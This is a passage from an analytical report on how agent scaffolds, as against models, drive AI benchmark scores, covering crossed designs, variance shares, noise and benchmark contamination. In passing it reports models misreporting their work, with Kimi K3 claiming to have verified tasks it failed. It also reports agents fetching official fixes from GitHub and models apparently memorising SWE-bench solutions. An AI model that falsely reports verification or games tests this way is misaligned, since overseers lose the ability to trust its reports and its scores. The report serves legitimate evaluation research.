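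The improvement is enormous in either case, but with other models the same mistake reverses the ranking. Under the official conditions, Sol scored 7.8%, about a quarter of Opus 5's 30.16%. Sol also scored 38.3%, but on easier games and with its reasoning retained. A reader who compared that score with Opus 5's could wrongly conclude that Sol is better at these games.

Even the runs behind the comparison of 62.7% with 7.8% may have used different prompts. The prompt in the April version of ARC Prize's paper only told the model that its reply would be carried over. By late September, the version Lencevicius used asked the model to include any context it wanted to keep. If Sol's official run used the older wording, Astra had a slightly more helpful prompt. In Lencevicius's runs, a sentence like this added 27 points, though with summaries rather than dropped turns.

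The nearest available figures for the two OpenAI models with their memory intact are 38.3% for Sol, which OpenAI measured on public games, and 99.9% for Astra, which ARC Prize measured on semi-private games. The semi-private games are harder, so Sol would probably have scored less than 38.3% on them, and Astra's lead is likely to be at least as large as the figures suggest.

The 99.95% for Opus 5 is a vendor's claim. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* advertises an open-source toolkit for building agents. It describes the scaffold as the same minimal one that developers use every day, but the code printed in the post wraps the general toolkit in a larger program. That program logs every board of the game, gives the agent a shell to search the log and write scripts, and executes the agent's plans from a queue. Much of it follows PRO-LONG, a system that other researchers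 had built for ARC-AGI-3. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and reports no check by ARC Prize.

The result is believable, since Opus 5 also completes all the public games in Tycho. It suggests that the model can work out those games when it has a full record and can write programs, which it did 734 times. Strands Agents compares the score with the official 30.16% to show how much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a scaffold, but the two scores were obtained with different memory, different tools and probably different games. Everyone who designed the scaffold also had access to the public games.

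## Dividing a score between model and scaffold

GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in the other, but another model might gain less from the same change, or do worse. To find out, evaluators use a crossed design, in which they run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. They can then work out how much of each score to attribute to the model, the scaffold, and the particular pairing.

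### Two models in two scaffolds

Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical agents, write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on run $r$ as

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average over all scaffolds, minus $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_h$ is the scaffold's average over all models, minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the average for that model-scaffold pair, minus the sum of $\mu$, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$. The noise $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the score of a single run, minus the pair's average.

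A small example comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, who used 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. OpenHands is an open platform for coding agents, and PI is a lean scaffold with four tools. Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% of the tasks in OpenHands and 30.2% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% and 60.3%. In numbers of tasks:

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
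| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

The model effect is +3.5 tasks for GPT and −3.5 for Claude. The scaffold effect is +2.5 tasks for OpenHands and −2.5 for PI. For Claude in OpenHands, adding these effects to the mean of 31 gives $31 - 3.5 + 2.5 = 30$ tasks, but it solved 36, so the interaction is +6. The interaction is also +6 for GPT in PI, and −6 for the other two pairs. In percentage points, the effects are about ±5.6 for the model, ±4.0 for the scaffold and ±9.5 for the interaction.

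GPT has the higher average across the two scaffolds, but a user works in one scaffold, not an average of both. On these tasks, Claude is the better choice in OpenHands and GPT in PI.

Each pair attempted each task only once, so noise and interaction are mixed together in these figures. Noise alone is unlikely to produce an interaction this large, though. If a task succeeds with probability $p$, its outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. Repeating a run of 63 tasks would therefore change the count by a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{63/4} \approx 4$ tasks. Each effect is a sum of four such counts, with plus and minus signs, divided by four, which gives a standard deviation of at most 2. The interaction is three times that. The scaffold effect of 2.5 is not clearly different from zero by this cautious standard. (The calculation assumes that tasks fail independently, and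 a fault at the provider could break many at once.)

### Five models in four scaffolds

The whole study has 66 configurations. Li and colleagues ran five models in OpenHands, PI, DeepSeek Harness (DSH) and openJiuwen on three benchmarks: the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, 120 general terminal tasks from TUA-Bench, and 99 professional workflows from ALE-CLI. They also ran Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex. Those two scaffolds fall outside the grid because each ran only one model, so a scaffold effect can't be separated from an interaction between model and scaffold. The table gives the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved.

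| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Maker's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

OpenHands is the only one of the four scaffolds in which Claude beats GPT. The best scaffold also depends on the benchmark for every model except Kimi, which does best in openJiuwen on all three. Models don't always do best in their own company's scaffold. Claude Code was best for Claude on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI but not on Terminal-Bench, and Codex was never best for GPT.

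Configurations that cost more didn't reliably solve more tasks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost \$4.66 per task in PI and \$19.94 in DSH, but it solved fewer tasks in DSH. Claude in PI was the most expensive of the 22 configurations on that benchmark, at \$20.28 per task, and solved 19 tasks.

openJiuwen has the highest average over the five models on each benchmark. It is a framework and not a finished product, so Li and colleagues assembled the agent themselves, and on two benchmarks they added a message that told the model how much time it had left. That may have given it an advantage there, but it also came first on ALE-CLI, where they added no such message.

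### Who starts the repair

To see why the pairings differ, Li and colleagues read ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. They found 192 signs of failure that the model could act on, such as error messages, and labelled what started each response. In 180 cases the model started it without a message from the scaffold asking for it. In 133 of the 192 cases the response was a diagnosis or a targeted fix, and 116 of these resolved the problem. So nearly all of this repair is trained iteration by the removal test, although the models' standing instructions may have encouraged some of it.

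The scaffold may matter more than this suggests, because the labels cover only failures that were visible in the model's context, and the scaffolds differed in what they put there. In the notation of the first section, the model can respond to a failure only if $U_h$ returns an observation of it, $C_h$ adds that observation to the context, and $T_h$ does not end the run first.

PI sets no time limit on shell commands. In 34 runs on Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench, the agent's last command never returned, and the model waited for a result until its time ran out. In one case, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image and called an image editor in a way that left the program waiting for input. In PI, the run ended after 40 minutes with no file. In openJiuwen, the same model made the same mistake, but the scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. After reading the timeout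 message, Kimi worked out that its script had no command to quit the editor, found that the image had already been saved, checked it and passed.

OpenHands can end a run too early because it stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and only one scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. When a reply hits the length limit, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, 48 of which went on to score above zero.

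This gives the interaction a fairly ordinary explanation. GPT sets its own time limit on 56–67% of its shell commands in PI, so it loses less from PI's missing default. Kimi has no comparable protection against its malformed edits, and does better in a scaffold that makes them less likely. If all models had the same habits, a better default would help them all equally and count as a scaffold effect. (Not every low score reflects a habit. Connection errors at the provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, and those runs count as failures.)

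Prompted checking did little in the same study. openJiuwen tells the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. Kimi got this reminder on 54 of its 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it decided none of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. Kimi failed 45 of the 63 tasks, and in 35 of those it reported at the end that it had verified everything. A scaffold can require another check, but the model still chooses what to compare. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared frame 40 of its design with frame 60 of its own model of the console, found no difference and declared success. After the reminder, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison. In the official test, 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

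Ten pairs of runs are a small sample, and all of them compare the same two scaffolds. The counts of hung commands and stopped runs are more reliable because they come from all the final attempts.

### Studies that disagree

Other experiments that hold the model fixed and change the scaffold find differences ranging from none measurable to 39 points. In February 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used general-assistant questions that need web searches and files. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared coding agents, while *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered office work and software projects. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by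 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, reported a surprising result on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce published research from its code and data.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds per model | Tasks | Difference between scaffolds, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2 | 2 | At least 69 families of tasks | Not significant |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50, once each | 0–8 points |
| Liu and Han | 7 | 3 | 45 hard and 445 other tasks, up to three times | Mostly under 5 points on the larger set, up to 14 on the hard one |
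| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 274, once each | 5.0–9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for one |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 63, 99 and 120, once each | 5–27 points |
| Starace | 5 | 3 | 139, three times each | 3–28 points |
| *CORE-Bench is solved* | 4 | 2 | About 40 | 10–36 points |

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert needs) that the model completes half the time. To see how much chance could affect its comparison of scaffolds, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two scaffolds were nearly tied. METR's Triframe scaffold generates several possible actions before each step and has copies of the model rate them. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of the resamples.

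METR looked for technical faults in the tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse, and corrected the scores where it found them. That check could only favour the companies' scaffolds, so it can't explain why they didn't score higher. But both scaffolds are products for working with a person, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be better at using the Codex scaffold.

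The 28-point gap in the GAIA study comes from Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. Those figures exclude runs that crashed on an error in Anthropic's interface, and counting the crashes as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools, a web browser for the ReAct loop and a search tool for the other. A third scaffold, which writes a plan and then carries it out, also had the search tool, so comparing it with the planner, actor and rater better isolates the effect of how the steps are arranged. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater and 86.0% with the third scaffold, so the arrangement alone can be worth about 11 points. Opus did about equally well with both, which suggests that the tools explain a good part of its 28-point gap.

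Starace also ran every model with its private reasoning switched off. An explicit planning step may therefore have supplied thinking that Opus would normally do on its own. If so, the gap would be smaller in normal use. GPT-5.5 gained at most 6 points from a better scaffold, even without reasoning.

In the study by Vats and Golev, the scaffolds solved nearly the same number of tasks but reported very different token use. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the agent used 28,142 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1,147,740 in OpenCode, about 40 times as many. The Goose figure looks too low, because it works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn and an agent normally resends its instructions and history with every call. Liu and Han found that even mini-SWE-agent, the leanest of their scaffolds, sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions per call before any history. Goose reports only a total,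 which probably leaves out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. Between OpenCode and OpenHands, whose counts come from the same kind of record, token use differs by a factor of 1.4 for one model and 1.8 for the other.

Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects outcomes more than rerunning the same scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold led consistently across the seven models. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference by a standard test. In the previous run, all three scaffolds had scored within 0.2 points of each other.

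A few pairings did show real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is again the length limit, since OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue a reply that the limit has cut off. Cut-off replies ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be chance.

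### When CORE-Bench changed its verdict

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran all models on CORE-Bench in one scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that a difference in score would reflect the models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, below the 51% of its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, then showed that Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of the two models.

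The team doesn't know why. It suggests that the Claude 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, which would be a case of the training mismatch described in the previous section. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher in Claude Code, by 14 and 18 points respectively, so the newer model again gained more.

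Carlini also found errors in the grading. The team read Opus 4.5's answers, accepted eight that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected, and removed one task that had become impossible, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. Some of the errors had gone unnoticed because earlier agents scored around 20% at best and rarely got far enough to trigger them. The 42% score still uses the old grading, so the 53-point rise to 95% combines 36 points from the new scaffold with 17 from better grading.

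The team had assumed that the pairing of model and scaffold mattered little enough for one scaffold to serve all models. Using the same scaffold throughout removes one source of variation, but each model's score still depends on how well that scaffold suits it. Measuring the size of this effect requires more than one scaffold.

### Do scaffolds outweigh models?

Zhang and colleagues, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and frontier models of comparable ability, the choice of scaffold often changes scores as much as the choice of model, or more. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. To test it, they compare scaffold variance, which is the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over models, with model variance, which is the variance of each scaffold's scores across models, averaged over scaffolds. In their own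 grid of three models and three scaffolds, with two runs on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the scaffold variance was 7.8 times the model variance.

That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues picked GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. They built the scaffolds to differ widely, from one without retries or context compression to one that checks itself at every step and can return to an earlier state. They report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is equivalent to the result of one run of one task.

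Each effect's share of the variation is the sum of its squares over the grid, divided by the total sum of squares. The table lists these shares for several grids. The shares for Li's and Zhang's grids are calculated from their published scores, and Wang and colleagues report their own.

| Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: 3 similar models, 3 different scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |
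| Li, Terminal-Bench 4: 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| The same, 3 best models only | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| The same, Claude and GPT in OpenHands and PI | 22% | 11% | 66% |
| Li, TUA-Bench: 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Li, ALE-CLI: 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Wang, medical tasks: 5 models, 5 scaffolds | 58% | 12% | 30% |

The first two rows show nearly opposite splits between model and scaffold. The next two use the same runs as the second but leave out some models or scaffolds. Dropping Kimi and DeepSeek, which solved few Terminal-Bench tasks, cuts the model's share from 88% to 48%. These percentages reflect each study's choice of models and scaffolds at least as much as they reflect AI agents in general. The choice of models also changed the result for Wang and colleagues. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold variance was 0.64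 times the model variance for their five models and 1.45 times for the three they treat as the main ones.

The thesis is limited to comparable models, which answers part of this objection. But if "comparable" means similar scores, the model variance is small by definition. Zhang and colleagues concede that they lack an independent test of comparability and that scaffolds affect the leaderboard they used. They also say that a grid with more model variance than scaffold variance would count against the thesis, but because the thesis is qualified by "often", no single grid can settle it.

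The split also depends on where the interaction between model and scaffold is counted. Zhang and colleagues add it to the scaffold's part, but it belongs to the model just as much. For Claude and GPT in OpenHands and PI, scaffold plus interaction makes up 78% of the variation, and model plus interaction makes up 89%, so either factor can be reported as explaining most of it. Wang and colleagues show that the interaction enters both of the averaged variances equally, so it never affects which one is larger.

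*How good is your harness?* compares the gain from picking the best scaffold with the gain from picking the best model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it finds that the two gains are comparable and that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. This measure also depends on which scaffolds and models are included.

A single broken pairing can also account for much of the variation in a grid. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, while none of the other nine models varied by more than 9.5 points. To test whether good pairings carry over to new tasks, Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tried these choices on another. The share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.5 points compared with using one scaffold for all models, but the average score changed by at most 0.14 points. So most of the apparent advantages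 of good pairings added little to the average score on new tasks.

It is also unclear whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. In Harness-Bench, models with higher scores varied less between scaffolds. Starace had predicted the same for GAIA, but on the harder questions the strongest Claude model varied the most. The thesis is therefore unproven as a general law, but its practical advice is much better supported. In several of these grids, two models change order between scaffolds by more than noise can explain, and a ranking that doesn't name the scaffold hides this.

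### Controlling tokens, retries and repeated runs

A fair comparison needs equal budgets, and a limit on turns doesn't provide them. Scaffolds define a turn differently, and one turn may include several calls to the model. Vats and Golev capped two of their scaffolds at 40 turns, but the third had no such setting. A limit on tokens or spending is easier to compare if it also covers the calls a scaffold makes on its own, such as those for writing summaries.

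Even an equal token limit can favour the scaffold that uses fewer tokens. METR gave Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens in each scaffold, and its score in Claude Code was still rising near that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and the time horizon barely changed, so the limit probably hadn't decided the result. Plotting the score against the tokens used shows the effect of every limit at once.

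Retries inside a scaffold count toward its budget too. Evaluators should compare a scaffold that makes five attempts and keeps one with a plain scaffold that is also allowed five, as in the Terminal-Bench study discussed earlier. When evaluators retry after technical faults, their rule for retrying must not depend on whether the answer was right. Starace's program reran crashed attempts but never wrong answers.

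The number of repeated runs should depend on how noisy the tasks are. If task $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$, two runs disagree on it with probability $2p_t(1-p_t)$, which is twice the variance of one outcome. So if two identical runs disagree on a share $f$ of $n$ tasks, the score of one run has variance $f/2n$. For the difference between two scaffolds with $k$ runs each, the standard deviation from noise is

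$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{nk}}.$$

With Liu and Han's 13% disagreement and 45 tasks, one run per scaffold gives a standard error of 5.4 points, so a 10-point gap can easily arise by chance. Four runs per scaffold halve the error to 2.7 points. On their larger set of 445 tasks, where about 7% of outcomes changed, it is 1.3 points with a single run. Liu and Han calculate that a standard test would detect a real difference of 13 points on the small set only about half the time, and one of 5 points on the large set four times in five. More runs reduce only this kind of noise. If the 45 tasks happen to suit one scaffold, repeating them won't remove that bias.

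Evaluators also have to look for broken pairings of model and scaffold before they interpret a gap in scores. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A good first check is to count the runs that ended without an answer, at a time limit or with a cut-off reply. These runs should count in a claim about what a customer will experience, because the customer would face the same failures. For a claim about what the model can do, an evaluator should repair the fault and report both scores.

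Some score differences come from neither the model nor the scaffold. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organisation Epoch AI got scores ranging from about 80% to below 40% on one science benchmark for the same open model, GLM-4.6, when it bought access from different providers. Li and colleagues therefore bought access to every model from its own maker. Internet access can matter as much. When Liu and Han's agents could browse the web, they fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents from connecting to anything except the model.

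Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold and switched off one part at a time to measure each part's effect. On web browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.18 with a running plan in its context. Without the plan, it scored almost zero and stopped sooner, with its median number of turns falling from 176.5 to 63. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.44 with or without the plan. The effect of even a single scaffold component can therefore depend on the model.

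## What a rising benchmark score says about progress

Claims about progress compare agents tested months or years apart. In that time the model and the scaffold have usually both changed, and the newer agent may do far more computation on each task. A chart of record scores shows the combined effect of all three changes.

### Splitting one gain between two causes

Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model, each with both an old and a new scaffold. The numbers are invented.

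| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 45% | 65% |

The record rose from 20% to 65%, a gain of 45 points. If the evaluator swaps the model first, the new model adds 25 points and the new scaffold then adds 20. If the evaluator swaps the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 points and the model then adds 35. The two splits differ because of the interaction effect described in the previous section: the new scaffold adds 10 more points with the new model than with the old one. Both splits total 45 points, and no further measurement can decide between them. Averaging them is a sensible convention, which game theorists call the Shapley value, and it credits the model with 30 points and the scaffold with 15.

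The new model's effect on the score is definite once the scaffold is specified. If scaffolds had not changed, the new model would have raised the score by 25 points. A company that now went back to the old model but kept its new scaffold would lose 35 points.

How much the new scaffold's benefit has grown also depends on the scale used. The scaffold adds 10 points to the old model's score and 20 to the new one's, so its benefit has doubled in absolute terms. But it multiplies the old model's score by 1.5 and the new model's by 1.44, so its relative benefit has stayed about the same.

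Computation per task is a third factor, which raises the number of combinations to test from four to eight. Its effect can be large. According to SWE-rebench, a leaderboard for software issues, GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many issues when it ran at high reasoning effort. A chart of record scores normally includes only two of the eight combinations, the one with everything old and the one with everything new.

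### One model in several scaffolds

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of coding agents for two years, are a real example of this. The benchmark contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects, which professional developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The agent gets the issue and the code, and its fix must pass tests the agent can't see.

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) examined all 79 entries on the public leaderboard up to May 2025. The median entry solved 44.2% of the issues and the best solved 68.2%. Submitters didn't have to explain how they got their results. The entries ranged from plain prompting to teams of agents, and each kind of design had at least one near-record score.

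Some entries use the same model in different scaffolds. *Agentless* (2024) lists GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent, 26.2% in AppMap Navie, 38.4% in AutoCodeRover-v2 and 38.8% in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. The range was wider a little earlier, when GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite in an early scaffold that only retrieved relevant files and 28.3% in CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

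Several versions of a scaffold can share one name. In August 2024, OpenAI ran GPT-4o once in Agentless with default or documented settings, and it scored 33.2%, which is 5.6 points below the later figure. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists GPT-4o in AutoCodeRover at 28.8%, almost ten points below the figure for AutoCodeRover-v2.

*Satori-SWE* also gives scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes it possible to repeat the invented calculation with real numbers.

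| | SWE-agent | Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 50.8% |

Of the 27.6 points between the lowest and highest scores, the model accounts for 10.4 or 12.0 and the scaffold for 17.2 or 15.6, depending on which is changed first. In this period, changing the scaffold could matter more than changing the model. However, Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and if the two entries used different versions, some of the 17.2 points attributed to the scaffold are due to the model. The scores are also reported without token counts, so any extra computation in Agentless counts as part of the scaffold's effect.

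### One scaffold with many models

To compare models in the same scaffold, SWE-bench's creators run every model in mini-SWE-agent, an agent of just 100 lines of code. The SWE-bench news list gives its score in July 2025 as 65%. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the best model in a new official run that month, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8%.

Even this scaffold has changed. Version 1 extracted the model's command from its written reply, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for tool calls. SWE-bench warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. Most of the 11.8-point rise probably comes from better models, but crediting all of it to them requires checking which scaffold version produced each score.

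Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers a longer period with mini-SWE-agent, and also reports tokens and cost. These are its figures for OpenAI's main models:

| Model | Issues solved | Tokens per issue | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 0.58 million | \$0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.8% | 1.82 million | \$0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 2.09 million | \$1.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 0.97 million | \$0.80 |
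| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 0.98 million | \$1.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 0.51 million | \$1.15 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 6.8 points while token use went up 3.6 times, so some of the gain may have come from working longer. Longer work doesn't explain the next gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.4 points higher than GPT-5.2 with a quarter of the tokens. Tokens are an imperfect measure of computation, since a larger model does more per token, but the cost per issue fell too. Anthropic's models show a similar rise, from 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, and both used about a million tokens per issue.

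Differences of a few points in such a series mean little. Vals AI's scores for the ten models in the official February run differ from the official scores by up to 3.4 points, even though both used the same scaffold. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 1.2 points in the official run but lost by 1.8 in Vals AI's run.

### What the late scores are worth

In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a particular function name that the issue didn't mention, and others checked for features that the issue didn't specify.

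The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. In one run, GPT-5.2 inferred from a library's release notes, recalled from training, that it would need a parameter the issue didn't explicitly ask for.

These figures raise doubts about the latest scores. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% is 82, so an agent that solved every other problem in the benchmark and none of these would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. OpenAI describes such problems as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Perhaps the audit was too harsh, or newer models may be good at guessing what a project's tests require. But an obvious explanation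 is that the models memorised the published fixes. Holding the scaffold fixed doesn't rule this out, because memorised fixes are stored in the weights and the comparison still counts them as progress in the model.

This problem affects the older scaffold comparison less. If GPT-4o's training data included some of the fixes, that was true for all four scaffolds, so the spread from 23.2% to 38.8% must still come mostly from the scaffolds. Vals AI now treats the benchmark as saturated and has stopped running new models on it.

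### Scaffolds measured in training computation

Ten points on one benchmark can be worth much more than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit, which is the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Let $P(C)$ be the score of a model trained with computation $C$, and $P_h(C)$ its score with the scaffold $h$. One then looks for the amount $C'$ at which a model without the scaffold does equally well:

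$$P(C') = P_h(C), \qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold raises the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training computation would. The definition assumes efficient training, so that $C$ is the least computation that reaches the score.

One example from Davidson and colleagues is LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, runs the code it writes and reflects on failures. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples. They estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5, and they put the gain from LATS above 10 because the smaller model did better than the larger one. But LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem. They also treat GPT-4 as a scaled-up GPT-3.5, though the two may differ in other ways.

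The unit is very sensitive to the slope of the curve it relies on. If the score rises by $b$ points with every tenfold increase in training computation, a scaffold that adds $\Delta$ points has a gain of

$$10^{\Delta/b}.$$

A ten-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.2 if $b$ is 20, and by 100 if $b$ is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated a factor of about 400 for LATS over a ReAct loop on HotpotQA, but they drew a line through two data points to get it and call the result very uncertain. If no amount of training would get the bare model to the same score, $C'$ doesn't exist. For example, a model without tools can't synthesize a chemical however large it is, so Davidson and colleagues give no figure for agents that do such work.

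Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included fine-tuning and data cleaning as well as scaffolds, had a gain above 5. The survey drew on other people's experiments, and its estimates have not become firmer since. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to project them forward, concludes that the existing data are insufficient and lists problems with the metric itself among its limitations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured compute-equivalent gains by experiment, but for improvements to training, tested on a language model of about 165 million parameters. It separates improvements whose benefit depends on the amount of computation from those, such as layer normalization, that help models of every size. Scaffolds should be separated in the same way, because a gain measured on GPT-3.5 is of little use in a forecast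 if it disappears with the next model.

### Whether scaffold gains last

There is good evidence that training makes some scaffolding unnecessary. In *Show HN* (2025), a Hacker News post, the SWE-bench team recalls that building an agent once meant working around a lot of silly behaviour, such as a model running the same failed command again. When training removes that habit, the code that guards against it is no longer needed. In July 2025 the 100-line agent scored 65%, only about three points below the top leaderboard score two months earlier.

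Vals AI also ran two models in commercial scaffolds, and both did worse there than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Claude Code, down from 88.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory, down from 82.6%. Claude Code and Codex finished in about a quarter of the time and at half the cost or less, so they may have lost points by stopping sooner. Factory took nearly as long as mini-SWE-agent and cost almost as much, which leaves its lower score unexplained. Claude Code may also have lost points by handing some actions to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which SWE-rebench gives as a possible reason for the product's lower ranking.

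However, scaffolds look less useful when a benchmark is near its ceiling. Agentless raised GPT-4o's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) from 0.30 to 0.63, a factor of 2.1. The same factor would lift a model from 95% to only 97.6%, so the gain in percentage points would be about five sixths smaller even though the scaffold improved the odds just as much.

Other scaffolding gains have held up or grown with stronger models. Agentless added slightly more to Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to the weaker GPT-4o. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, and that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. However, they estimated smaller gains from chain-of-thought on newer models. On CORE-Bench, the newer Claude models gained more from Claude Code than the older ones. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest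 models available, still gained at least 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a harness that kept more of the model's working in memory.

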